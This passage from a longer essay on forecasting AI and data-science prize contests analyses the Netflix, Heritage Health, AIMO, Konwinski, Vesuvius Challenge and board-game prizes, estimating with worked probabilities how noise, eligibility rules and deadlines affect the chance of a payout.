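This makes a 10% reduction in RMSE harder than it sounds. If σ were 0.80, Cinematch's avoidable error would be √(0.9525² − 0.80²), or about 0.52. At the prize threshold of 0.8572, the avoidable error would be 0.31, which is 40% lower. If σ were 0.85, entrants would have to remove about three-quarters of the avoidable error, and if σ were above the threshold, they could win only by luck.

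Researchers suspected that noise was the obstacle. In March 2008 the recommender-system group GroupLens asked whether the teams were finally reaching the limit set by people's inability to rate films consistently, and added that it had thought this limit was reached before the contest began. Slee had raised the same worry in 2007, citing a review which found that the best systems on other, smaller data sets did not get below an RMSE of about 0.73. But that is well below Netflix's threshold, so if Netflix's customers were about as consistent as those raters, entrants still had plenty of room to improve.

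The direct way to estimate σ is to ask people to rate the same films twice. If the noise in the two ratings is independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of σ√2. For example, if half the repeat ratings match and the other half differ by one star, σ is about 0.5. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, a study of users on a commercial film site, found that researchers can estimate the limit from data collected from users. Entrants had no access to Netflix's customers, but they could have asked volunteers to rate films twice. People may remember their first rating, though, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

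Feuerverger and colleagues concluded that 10% was close to the best anyone could do with this data. They also reported that averaging the top two teams' final predictions gives 0.8555, an improvement of 10.19%. The formula for averaging implies a correlation of about 0.994 between the two teams' errors. Two large groups working mostly apart made almost the same errors, as one would expect near a noise limit. But both groups had read the same papers and used similar models, so they may also have missed the same patterns.

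### The Heritage Health Prize

Heritage Provider Network asked entrants to use anonymised medical records to predict how many days each patient would spend in hospital the following year. The contest ran from 4 April 2011 to 4 April 2013. Heritage also offered $230,000 in progress prizes for the top two teams at six, twelve and eighteen months. KDnuggets' *Heritage Provider Network Awards $80K to the Progress Prize Winners* (2012) reported that the team Market Makers won the twelve-month prize.

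After two years, no team had reached the Heritage Health Prize's accuracy threshold. In June 2013 Heritage paid $500,000 to the leading team, POWERDOT, and said in *$3million Heritage Health Prize Challenge Continues* (2013) that the $3 million offer would stay open until a team met "the required benchmark". insideBIGDATA's *Health Datapalooza Forum* (2014) nevertheless called POWERDOT the winning team.

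The failure may have occurred because the records did not contain enough information. Lack of effort seems an unlikely explanation, since the prize money was three times Netflix's and insideBIGDATA reported a rumour that some financial companies had hired data scientists to work only on the competition.

The Heritage Health Prize threshold is usually given as an error of 0.4, though this figure is less well documented than Netflix's. The error was a version of RMSE that compares ln(1 + days in hospital) instead of days, so that a few very long stays do not dominate the score.

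Noise alone could make the 0.4 threshold unattainable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every patient has a 10% chance of a three-day hospital stay and otherwise has no stay. The outcome on the logarithmic scale is either ln 4 ≈ 1.386 or zero. Even the best possible prediction from these odds has an error of 1.386 × √(0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.416. If the chance is 8%, the minimum error is 0.376, which is below the threshold.

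Better records would reduce the error, but perhaps not by much. Suppose the average risk of hospital admission is 10%, and the records let a system split patients into two equal groups with risks of 2% and 18%. Even with this ninefold difference in risk, the minimum error falls only from 0.416 to 0.401. Hospital admissions often depend on accidents and infections that no earlier record could reveal.

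An entrant could have looked for such a limit by grouping patients with nearly identical records and measuring how much their outcomes differed. This is the closest equivalent to asking someone to rate a film twice. If the error within these groups stayed above 0.4 as the matches got closer, the threshold probably could not be met. Loose matches overstate the noise because they mix patients whose risks a better model could tell apart. With detailed records, there may be too few close matches to tell.

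Before agreeing to merge, two strong teams could also have averaged their predictions to see how far the error fell. A large drop would have meant that the individual teams' scores understated what the data allowed, as they did in the Netflix contest in the spring of 2009. If the averaged predictions were barely better than either team's own and their error was still well above 0.4, a forecaster should have sharply lowered the estimated chance of a win, even with months left and $3 million on offer.

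## The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize and the Konwinski Prize

The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize and the Konwinski Prize pay only for openly shared models. This rule excludes most frontier models, including the strongest systems of the day, whereas the difficulty in the Netflix and Heritage contests was how much the data allowed anyone to predict. Closed systems reached gold-medal standard in mathematics in July 2025, but no one appears to have won the $5 million AIMO grand prize by December 2026. The Konwinski Prize offers $1 million for a score of 90% on software problems, and the best entrant in its first round scored 7.5%.

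### A $10 million fund for open mathematical AI

XTX Markets, a trading firm, set up the AIMO Prize in November 2023. It modelled the goal on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students write proofs for six problems worth seven points each. According to XTX Markets' *$10mn AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize Launches*, half of the $10 million is a grand prize for the first publicly shared model that enters an AIMO-approved competition and performs at gold-medal standard. The other half is for progress prizes, which AIMO runs on Kaggle.

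Answers for the progress prizes are easier to mark. In the 2026 round, every answer was a whole number from 0 to 99,999, so a computer could check it. A program got full credit for a correct number even if its reasoning was wrong.

The first round combined guaranteed and threshold prizes. XTX Markets set aside $253,952 of a $1.048 million pool for the top five teams, provided they met minimum standards. The rest, about $795,000, was for the first team to score at least 47 out of 50 on both the public and private leaderboards. If no team did, the money would roll over to the next year. Winners also had to publish their code, methods, data and model parameters.

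### 29, 34, then one short of the bar

No team has reached 47 in any of the three rounds.

| Round | Level of the problems | Best score out of 50 | Points short of 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | below national olympiad | 29 | 18 |
| 2025 | national olympiad | 34 | 13 |
| 2026 | up to international olympiad | 46 on a leaderboard | 1 |

The first winner, Numina, beat 1,160 other teams and received $131,072, according to ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*. XTX Markets (2024) then doubled the prize pool to $2.097 million and announced 100 new problems, chosen to be hard to solve by guesswork or brute-force calculation. A team from Nvidia won that round with a score of 34, according to its report, *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025). Scores rose even as the problems got harder, unlike in the ARC Prize, where the best score fell when the puzzles became harder.

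The winning score for 2026 is less certain. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) lists 46 as the top leaderboard score, but the final ranking differed a good deal from the live one, so the winner may have scored less. Kosuke Nakago, who also took part, said in a talk that July, *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* (Nakago, 2026), that nobody had reached the threshold of 47. The extra prize, which a forum post, *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025), put at $1,589,248, therefore went unpaid.

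A forecaster could easily have thought otherwise after reading NII's *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026). This announcement of a July event said that AIMO had awarded more than $2.5 million that year. That is more than the whole fund described in the forum post, so it probably includes other contests or money that AIMO offered but did not pay.

### Why the last point was hard to get

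Nitarach's 42 submissions show why the trend in the best score was an unreliable basis for a forecast. The best score rose from 38 on 1 December 2025 to 46 by April 2026, and extending that trend would have predicted 47 within weeks.

Entrants had one Nvidia H100 processor for five hours, or about six minutes per problem. Nitarach used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. His program made eight parallel attempts at each problem, and each attempt could run its own Python code. It stopped when four attempts agreed, and otherwise chose the answer by a weighted vote.

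He ran this system 21 times without changing it. The scores ranged from 34 to 42, with an average of 39.3 and a standard deviation of 1.7. He then tried to make the eight attempts less alike by telling some to start with small cases and others to work backwards, but nothing reliably improved the average. One set of instructions scored 41 the first time, then 38 and 34 when he repeated it. Swapping in the smaller gpt-oss-20b lowered the average to 31.0, a far larger effect than most changes to the instructions had.

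With those figures, 47 is about 4.5 standard deviations above the average, so resubmitting the same system would practically never reach it. But an analysis by the organisers, cited by Nitarach, found that twenty attempts by gpt-oss-120b included the correct answer for about 45.5 of the 50 private problems, and a hundred attempts for about 49.

The program had to submit a single answer, and voting selects the most common one among its attempts. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win. For the 2025 round, Nvidia's team had trained a model to compare candidate solutions and pick the best, but could not fit it into the time limit.

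Luck also mattered. Nakago argued that entrants did best with programs that budgeted their time aggressively because, although these scored lower on average, they had a better chance of a very high score. He estimated that about four in 200 such entries would reach 45.

For a rough idea of the odds of a 47, suppose each entry's score follows a normal distribution with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 2.4, which matches his estimate of four in 200. Each entry then has about a 0.18% chance of scoring 47 on one test, and the chance that at least one of the 200 does so is about 30%. If a team must also score 47 on the public leaderboard, as in the 2024 rules, and can try there 42 times, the chance falls to about 2.5%. The 46 on the live board was the best of thousands of submissions, so it was much weaker evidence of an imminent win than it looked.

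### Gold medals for closed systems

Closed models had met the same threshold a year earlier. Nitarach cites a joint evaluation by OpenAI and AIMO in March 2025 in which commercial models, given enough computing power, solved all 50 problems from the second round, while the best entrant solved 34. The hardware limits caused part of that gap, so the scores overstate how much better the closed models were.

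That July, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-level results at the IMO. According to Newswav's *DeepMind and OpenAI just won gold*, the IMO's president confirmed DeepMind's score of 35 out of 42. OpenAI had not officially entered, but it tested its model on the same six problems and had former medallists grade the proofs. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* reproduces a statement by OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei that the model solved five problems in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access.

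Outside researchers soon got similar results from models that anyone could pay to use. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had a model write a proof, check it for errors and revise it repeatedly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems this way. When the researchers instead picked the best of 32 attempts, the same models scored between 21.4% and 38.1%. The IMO uses new problems each year, so models released before the contest could not have memorised them. GPT-5 came out a few weeks afterwards, so its release date does not rule out memorisation.

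Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* warns against treating the 2025 medals as evidence of a leap in ability. Five of that year's problems were easy or medium by olympiad standards, which had happened only once before since 2000. The sixth was exceptionally hard. A system that could reliably solve medium problems but nothing harder would therefore have scored 35 points, the same as DeepMind's.

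Even with typical problems, a six-problem contest is a noisy test. If a system has an 80% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, its chance of solving at least five is

6 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2 + 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.66

If an open model needs full solutions to five of six problems, its chance of success is 0.42 when it has a 70% chance of solving each one, and 0.89 when it has a 90% chance. A forecaster who is sure that the model can solve 80% of olympiad problems should still expect it to fall short about one time in three.

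### Open models a year later

By the 2026 olympiad, open models had apparently reached gold too. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra that officially scored 30 points, one above the gold cutoff. The system combined versions of the model that Nvidia had trained to write, check, grade and improve proofs. It used no tools or formal proof software.

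Unofficial tests support the same conclusion. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026) also reported 30 points, for the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash. In The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), investor Deedy Das said that four models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, scored a perfect 42 when he gave them the problems. Cline sells coding software and Das's test was informal, so Nvidia's officially graded result is the best evidence of the three. It puts open models at most a year behind closed ones at this standard.

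Nvidia's system used about 4,800 GPU-hours for six problems, while a Kaggle entrant in 2026 was allowed five GPU-hours for fifty problems. If the processors were comparable, Nvidia's system used about 8,000 times as much computing time per problem as the entrant was allowed. An open model can therefore match the closed systems' result and still be useless to an entrant under tight hardware limits.

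A claim of olympiad gold may also be weak evidence of how a model will do in other mathematics contests. The organisers used the problems from AIMO's third round to test Nemotron-Cascade-2-30B-A3B, a smaller model whose developers claimed gold-level performance on the 2025 olympiad. According to Nitarach, gpt-oss-120b outperformed it on both the public and private sets, whether each model had one attempt or a hundred.

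### What the grand prize still requires

A score of 47 on Kaggle would not have won the grand prize. XTX Markets' proposed design principles require a model to read the problems in the same form as human contestants and write solutions that an expert panel can grade by olympiad standards. The model must do this in an AIMO-approved competition, and the entrant must have followed AIMO's sharing rules by the time AIMO awards the prize.

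These conditions could explain why Nvidia's result did not lead to a payout. Nvidia submitted its proofs to the IMO's organisers, and the IMO counts for the grand prize only if AIMO has approved it. Nvidia would also have had to share everything the sharing rules cover.

In June 2026, AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest with six olympiad-style problems and expert grading of proofs. This format is close to the grand prize's, but entrants could build only on the OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus families of models. These are "fully open", meaning their developers publish the training data and code as well as the parameters. The rule excluded Nemotron, DeepSeek and Kimi K3, the open models with reported gold-level results.

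AIMO does not appear to have announced a grand prize winner, so the $5 million was probably still on offer in December 2026, 17 months after the closed systems' results. Traders on Manifold's *Will the AIMO Grand Prize be won before 2026?* at one point put the chance at 52%.

### The Konwinski Prize

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, announced his prize in December 2024. In *konwinski prize* (Konwinski, 2024), he offered $1 million to the first open-source AI to exceed 90% on a new version of SWE-bench, which tests whether a program can resolve real problems, or "issues", reported in public software projects. Entrants could use only open-source code and open-weight models.

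SWE-bench's test problems are public, so developers can train on them. Konwinski pointed out that hiding the list of problems would not have solved this. The issues and their fixes come from GitHub, a public code-sharing site that companies use to train most models, so a model might have seen the correct fix even if its developer had never looked at the test.

The K Prize, as Konwinski calls it, avoids this by choosing the problems last:

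1. Entrants submit their finished programs by a deadline.
2. The organisers accept no changes during the following months, while programmers go on reporting and fixing new issues.
3. The organisers collect some of these issues and run the submitted programs on them.

A program cannot have memorised a fix written after the program was submitted. It may still have learned the project's older code well, but a human programmer working on the project would know that code well too.

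OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* later reported evidence that models were more likely to pass if they had seen the older benchmark's problems in training. Some of the automated tests check for details that the issue description does not mention, and a model that has memorised the original fix can supply them.

The first round of the K Prize closed in March 2025 with 616 teams, according to *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (Konwinski, 2025). Eduardo Rocha de Andrade won $50,000 with a score of 7.5%. The programs had to run offline with limited computing power, and Konwinski said the large AI companies would have scored differently with their biggest models. Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools* wrongly presented 7.5% as the score of "top AI models".

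Fresh problems make forecasting harder because nobody can study the test in advance and its difficulty may change from one round to the next. Collecting the issues also takes time. Konwinski planned to announce winners on 11 June, three months after entries closed, but the result came in July, so forecasters have to allow for a delay, as they did with Netflix.

The 90% threshold may also have been out of reach for any honest entrant. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem version that human reviewers had already screened, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, so a system that failed only these would score about 84%. Konwinski's team adapted SWE-bench's method of collecting issues, so its test may have had similar faults, and entrants who couldn't memorise solutions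 would lack the usual way to pass faulty tests. Such tests limit scores much as noise in Netflix's ratings did, although organisers can raise the limit by removing bad tests.

Konwinski repeated his $1 million pledge when the first round closed and said that his team was working on the next phase. As of April 2026, the Laude Institute, the nonprofit he launched, had not mentioned a second round in its list of updates, but he does not seem to have withdrawn the offer. Until he opens another round, the monthly chance of a win is zero, however good open models become.

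### From a closed pass to an eligible one

Unlike the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, the K Prize provides almost no evidence about the eligibility factor, the chance that an eligible entrant passes the bar once some system has. This is because no closed model has a published score on the issues that Konwinski's team collected. The 7.5% result belongs in a base rate of unpaid prizes, but also counting it as a case of open models failing to follow a closed one assumes that a closed model had passed.

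In AIMO's 2025 progress round, commercial models solved all 50 problems at about the time the contest was ending, and the next round had harder problems. The case is therefore censored, like ARC-AGI-1 after o3-preview, because we can't observe how long entrants would have taken to match that result. Open models reached olympiad gold within a year of the first models to do so, which is close to the four to nine months that eligible ARC entrants needed in 2026. The ARC entrants won their prize because ARC Prize was running a contest that accepted their models. The AIMO grand prize stayed unclaimed because AIMO apparently had no such contest for the open models with gold-level results.

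When a prize depends on the organiser's plans in this way, a forecaster can split the eligibility factor further. For the AIMO grand prize by the end of 2027, the forecaster might put the chance that some open model is good enough at 0.95, since one probably is already. Suppose there is then a 0.5 chance that AIMO holds an approved contest that admits such a model in time, and a 0.6 chance that an entrant reaches gold on that contest's six problems within its hardware limits. With these invented numbers, the eligibility factor is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 0.29. Better open models can raise the first number by only 0.05, so the forecaster would learn more from AIMO's next rules than from the next model release.

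## The Vesuvius Challenge

The Vesuvius Challenge let entrants use any method, whereas the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize excluded the strongest models. When the challenge opened in March 2023, the main doubt was whether anyone could use X-ray scans to read ancient scrolls that are too fragile to open. Three students won the $700,000 grand prize with an entry submitted by the 31 December deadline. The organisers then offered a prize for reading 90% of four scrolls by the end of 2024, but nobody came close.

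### How to read a closed scroll

When Vesuvius erupted in AD 79, it carbonised a library of papyrus scrolls in the Roman town of Herculaneum. Hundreds survive, but scholars who tried to unroll them often damaged or destroyed them (Kolirin, 2026, *Papyrus scroll burnt to a crisp during Vesuvius eruption deciphered with help*).

Vesuvius Challenge (2024) describes how to read one without opening it:

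1. Researchers scan the scroll with X-rays from a particle accelerator to get a 3D image.
2. People or software trace the crumpled layers of papyrus through the scan and flatten them into a sheet. This is called segmentation.
3. A machine-learning model looks for ink on the flattened sheet.

The ink barely shows up in X-rays. Before the contest, the computer scientist Brent Seales and his lab had detected it only in loose fragments, where they could check the results against photographs of the visible writing.

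A model that has learned the shapes of Greek letters might draw letters that are not there. The organisers therefore discouraged models that process more than half a millimetre of papyrus at a time, because an area half a millimetre wide is too small to contain a whole letter.

### The 2023 rule and the early odds

Vesuvius Challenge's *$700k/$100k/$50k Grand Prize (Dec 31)* required four passages of at least 140 characters each, with no more than 15% of the characters missing or illegible. That meant at least 119 legible characters per passage, or 476 in all. Scholars had to recognise each letter without guessing from the context.

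If no team met the written criteria, the organisers could still pay one that came very close. It was therefore slightly more likely that they would pay a team than that a team would meet the criteria.

Nat Friedman, a technology investor who founded the challenge with Seales and Daniel Gross, was optimistic in public. In his launch post of 15 March, reproduced by My Modern Met, he promised "we'll do it in 2023". A week later, in an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he put the chance at 50%, according to *Metascience of the Vesuvius Challenge*. After the win, the organisers said most of them had put the chance below 30%.

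Both figures are imperfect evidence. Friedman was trying to recruit entrants, which gave him a reason to sound hopeful. The organisers published the lower figure only once they knew the outcome, when long odds made the success more impressive. There seems to have been no public prediction market on the 2023 prize. A Manifold question, *Will the Vesuvius Challenge recover at least one known lost work*, stood at 58% in late 2025, but it concerns a different achievement and runs to 2030.

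### From March to December 2023

The prize could be won only if the scans contained ink that software could find, somebody mapped enough papyrus, and a team used both to produce four legible passages in time. The table gives invented probabilities for these conditions, each assuming the earlier ones hold, to show roughly how the news should have changed a forecast.

| Date | News | Ink | Mapping | Passages in time | Chance of a win |
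|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | No letters yet from any closed scroll | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Late July | Large areas mapped, but fragment models fail on scrolls | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| August | A contestant sees ink inside a scroll | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 12 October | First word, then several columns | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In April the organisers paid $10,000 for open-source tools. This should hardly have changed the estimate, since it showed only that people were taking part.

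In early summer the organizers hired a small team to trace papyrus by hand, and by July the team had flattened hundreds of square centimetres. The prize required only four passages, so this mostly solved the mapping problem. A $100,000 Kaggle contest to detect ink in the loose fragments ended on 14 July. Hundreds of teams entered and built excellent models, but these did not seem to work on the scrolls. With less than six months left, the estimated chance of the prize being won should have been about the same as at the start.

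The biggest news came in early August. Casey Handmer, a contestant, had spent hours looking at the flattened scans and noticed a cracked texture that formed letters. This was the first convincing evidence of ink inside a closed scroll. Other contestants looked for more of this texture and found little, so there was still a good chance that nobody would recover enough text to win the prize.

*First word discovered in unopened Herculaneum scroll by 21yo computer science student* (Vesuvius Challenge, 2023) reports that Luke Farritor trained a model on the cracks and found the word "porphyras", meaning purple. Youssef Nader then produced a clearer image of the same word by adapting a model from the Kaggle contest. The agreement made a false pattern less likely, but Nader's result was not fully independent evidence because he had chosen that spot after seeing Farritor's result.

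The organisers announced both finds on 12 October. Farritor had already shared early images on X and Discord, so a forecaster following the contestants' discussions could have raised their estimate sooner.

The first word gave scholars only 13 letters, compared with the 476 that the grand prize required. A few days before the announcement, Nader's model had produced a more encouraging image, which showed four and a half columns of text. The organisers now called the grand prize "definitely achievable". But many of the letters in that image were hard to read, so a forecaster had reason to stop at about 80%. Good News Network's *Herculaneum scrolls* later reported that almost all the other entries were only about 30% legible.

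### Entries in the final minutes

Several teams submitted entries just before midnight on 31 December. The organisers spent January reproducing the methods and having scholars read the images. On 5 February 2024, they announced that Nader and Farritor had won together with Julian Schilliger. Their entry contained the four passages plus another 11 columns, more than 2,000 characters in total. Three other teams received $50,000 each.

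The rules favoured the first qualifying entry, so a team that was sure of its result should have submitted immediately. Most teams probably were not sure, and extra days let them make their images more legible. The Netflix Prize also ended in a rush of submissions.

This matters for a forecaster who is watching a deadline approach. Suppose the estimate is 80% on 12 October, with 80 days left, and nobody has won by 21 December. If a winning entry was equally likely to arrive on any day, one-eighth of the original 80% remains, and the chance of a win is now

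0.10 / (0.10 + 0.20) ≈ 0.33

If half of the original 80% probability was for a win in the last ten days, the chance of a win with ten days left and no winner is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20) ≈ 0.67. A forecaster who ignores last-minute entries would therefore give half the correct probability.

Both calculations also assume that news of a winning entry gets out immediately. In this contest the organisers announced nothing until they had reviewed the entries, so the silence in December was hardly evidence, and the forecaster could have stayed near 80%. But the forecast for whether they would announce a winner by 31 December should have been close to zero by then.

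### The 2024 grand prize

In 2023 the winners and organisers read about 5% of one scroll. Vesuvius Challenge's *2024 Prizes* offered $100,000 to the first team to read 90% of each of four scrolls. If the scrolls were equal in size, the new prize required reading 72 times as much text for one-seventh of the money.

The 2023 rule let contestants choose passages from anywhere in two scrolls, so they could win with the best-preserved papyrus. To read 90% of every scroll, they would also have to deal with layers that the eruption had crushed together. At more than $100 per square centimetre, human labour was affordable for a small area but far too expensive for the whole collection.

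The organisers added smaller prizes for intermediate steps. One was $100,000 for automating the segmentation of the area read in 2023, with at most four hours of human input. Three others were $30,000 each for the first 25 letters in Scrolls 2, 3 and 4.

According to Vesuvius Challenge's *Awarding the amazing autosegmentation work from 2024*, nobody conclusively recovered text from any of those three scrolls. Two teams entered the automation contest, but scholars could read less in their results than in the 2023 ones, so the entrants had not yet automated the 5% that people had already read. The organisers blamed the failure to win the grand prize on both the incomplete automation and the lack of text from three of the four scrolls.

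A forecaster could have predicted this. Reading 90% of a scroll requires first finding letters in it, so the chance of winning the grand prize could not exceed the chance of finding letters in all of Scrolls 2, 3 and 4. This upper limit fell with each month that the prizes for finding letters went unclaimed.

### Which intermediate prizes are informative

The Vesuvius Challenge suggests that intermediate prizes reveal progress early. All three winners in 2023 had already won smaller prizes, including Schilliger, who won his for segmentation tools. Progress prize winners had to publish their code or research, so the public could follow most of the steps towards the grand prize. In the 2026 ARC contest, by contrast, papers gave little sign that anyone was near the threshold.

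These prizes also made a win more likely. The organisers believed that with only a grand prize, teams would have kept their discoveries secret and no team would have solved every part of the problem. A forecaster should therefore raise the estimate somewhat when an organiser announces such prizes, even before anyone wins one.

Only prizes with a fixed target help much in judging how far teams still are from the goal. Vesuvius Challenge's published list of awards shows $280,500 in monthly open-source prizes between March and December 2024. The organisers gave these for useful contributions of any kind and kept paying them throughout a year in which no team met any of the fixed targets.

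The same list records a $60,000 award under the name of the automated segmentation prize. The two teams that had fallen short received $30,000 each for their work. Anyone compiling past successes from the list alone would wrongly count the award as a threshold prize that was won.

### A whole scroll, eighteen months late

In February 2025 the organisers lowered their target to a single scroll, raised the prize to $200,000 and relaxed the requirement for legible ink. Vesuvius Challenge's *New Prizes and an Update on Progress* reported that, in one region of Scroll 5, the organisers had reduced the number of times the software jumped to the wrong layer from about 11 to zero in just over two weeks. The method still failed where the top of the scroll had been crushed. The list of awards shows no winner of the $200,000, although a team won $60,000 in May 2025 for finding a scroll's title.

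The organisers' researchers, building on contestants' work, announced the first complete reading of a closed scroll on 25 June 2026. It was Scroll 4, which had yielded no confirmed letters in 2024, so an unclaimed intermediate prize does not prove that a task is impossible. But Scroll 4 was also an unusually small target. Vesuvius Challenge's *An entire Herculaneum scroll has been read for the first time* (2026) explains that earlier attempts to open it had destroyed the outer layers. The remaining core is about 8 centimetres high, down from an original 19 to 24 centimetres, and contains the lower parts of some 22 columns.

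Nearly eighteen months after the 2024 deadline, researchers had read one of the four scrolls in full. They had also unwrapped about 140 columns of Scroll 1 using a new, higher-resolution scan, in which the ink is directly visible and matches the text from 2023. Better scans contributed to this progress along with better software, so a forecast based on software alone would have missed part of the cause.

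### The prize for June 2027

On the day of that announcement, Friedman offered another $1 million, of which $800,000 is for first place. Vesuvius Challenge's *Open Prizes* requires a team to unroll one of 13 other scrolls completely by 25 June 2027, with at least 70% of the surviving characters legible in each column. The team may use no more than eight hours of human input on the scroll and may not use a higher-resolution scan of it. The prize was still open in late November 2026.

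Interest has grown since the offer. Vesuvius Challenge's *$33.5K awarded in July* reports 58 submissions for progress prizes that month, and its *We are cooking* reports 11 for an earlier month that year. In October and November the organisers paid five prizes of $50,000 for the first letters in five scrolls.

The new letters should raise the estimate for June 2027, but by much less than the first word did in October 2023. Only one of the five scrolls, PHerc. 211, is among the 13 that count for the grand prize. It is a plausible candidate because a contestant has already unrolled a significant length of it. But much more work remains than in 2023, when a grand prize entry followed the announcement of the first letters by 80 days. A team with its first letters then needed only four good passages, while a team working on PHerc. 211 has to recover every column, including those in damaged areas,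 almost without human help.

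## Prizes for computers that win at chess, Go and Arimaa

Each Vesuvius grand prize gave entrants about a year at most. Prizes for programs that beat strong human players at board games stayed open much longer, and their results show how a deadline a decade or more away affects a forecast.

| Prize | Offered | Deadline | Program first achieved the feat | Share of the window used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
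| Fredkin Prize (chess) | 1980 | none reported | May 1997 | cannot be computed; took 17 years |
| Ing Prize (Go) | about 1986 | end of 2000 | March 2016 | all of it, without a win |
| Arimaa Challenge | 2003 | start of 2020 | April 2015 | about 72% |

In these contests, programs play a human opponent instead of taking a hidden test. Entrants cannot memorise the opponent's moves in advance, but the opponent can improve or learn a program's weaknesses, so the prize may become harder to win while it is open.

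### The Fredkin Prize

In 1980, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin offered a $100,000 prize for the first program to defeat a reigning world chess champion, according to Peterson (1997). IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997. That July, the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize* reported that three of Deep Blue's creators, Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane, would split the money. Neither account mentions a closing date. The win came about 17 years after the offer, which would have been too late for a ten-year deadline and about 85% of the way through a twenty-year one.

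There was also a $10,000 intermediate prize for the first computer to perform above 2500, roughly grandmaster level, over 25 consecutive games. The number is an Elo rating. A player rated d points above an opponent should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. An advantage of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and 400 points gives 0.91.

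Hsu's earlier machine, Deep Thought, met the condition in December 1988 with a performance rating of about 2660, according to Nagle and Hsu (1988). Over 25 games against equal opponents with no draws, luck alone gives a performance rating a standard deviation of about 70 points, so 160 points above the required rating was a clear pass, though the rule let a team choose its best run of games. Berliner (1989), in *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize*, reported that bugs had hurt the machine's play at the US Open that August, where it tied for eighteenth place.

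### Projecting chess ratings

Designers of chess machines had few chances to test them against the best humans, so they had to forecast the machines' strength on the human rating scale, according to Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. Anyone following the prize could do the same. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives the first complete chess program a rating of about 800 in 1957, though the figure comes from an unsourced graph. Belle, a Bell Labs machine, reached 2203 in September 1983, and Creative Computing (1984) called it the first program to become a US Master. Deep Thought had a US rating of 2551 by the end of 1988, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, and 2552 in the summer of 1990.

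The table extends straight lines through these ratings to 2850, about the highest rating Kasparov ever reached.

| Forecast made in | Ratings used | Points gained per year | Date of reaching 2850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 1957 and 1983 | 54 | late 1995 |
| 1988 | 1983 and 1988 | 67 | mid-1993 |
| 1990 | 1957 and 1990 | 53 | early 1996 |

All three dates are too early. The two lines based on decades of progress miss by less than two years, and the line based on the five fastest years misses by four. A forecaster in 1983 would have had to guess the target rating, because no human had yet reached 2850, and each 50 points of error in that guess moves the date by about a year. The machines' US ratings are also not exactly comparable with Kasparov's international rating.

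Expert opinion was less consistent than the ratings. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* recounts that the chess master David Levy bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and won the bet. In 1984, experts on a conference panel disagreed about whether a machine would ever beat the best human, although the rating trend already pointed to this happening in the mid-1990s.

Ratings kept rising through both faster hardware and better software. Deep Thought's designers relied mainly on speed. The rating of a rival machine, Hitech, rose from 2150 in 1985 to 2413 in 1990 without faster hardware, according to its developer, Hans Berliner (Berliner and Hsu, 1990). Better software therefore added about 53 points a year, so a slowdown in hardware would not have stopped progress.

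The prize required winning one match, which is easier than being the stronger player. AI Impacts dates the first machine rating above the human record to 2006, nine years after Deep Blue's win. A program rated 100 points below the champion has an expected score of 0.36 per game. Ignoring draws, it would win a six-game match about 13% of the time. If it played one match a year, it would have an even chance of winning at least one in five years. Draws would make an upset less likely. The champion also has to agree to play, and somebody has to pay for the machine. In late 1989, after Hitech and Deep Thought had beaten well-known grandmasters, IBM began the programme that led to Deep Blue.

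### The Ing Prize

In Go, two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A weaker player can start with a handicap of extra stones on the board.

The Ing Prize included intermediate prizes for winning handicap games. According to Smart Games, the website of the Go programmer David Fotland, the winner of a yearly computer tournament played three youth champions, typically strong amateurs aged about 12. Each time a program won one of these prizes, the handicap for the next one fell. The top prize, for beating a top professional in a best-of-seven match, was 40 million New Taiwan dollars, or about US$1.6 million at the exchange rate Fotland used. The organisers offered it only through 2000.

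computer-go.info's *1998 ING Cup* gave an easier condition for the million-dollar prize: beating a newly qualified professional. The difference could have decided a close forecast, but no program came near either version. In 1995 the program HandTalk beat two of its three young opponents with a 13-stone handicap. It would have needed to gain those 13 stones, and then more to face a top professional, within five years. At the final contest, in November 2000, the winning program lost all three games with nine stones, as computer-go.info's *2000 Ing Computer Goe World Championships* reports. That was the fifteenth annual contest, which dates the first to about 1986.

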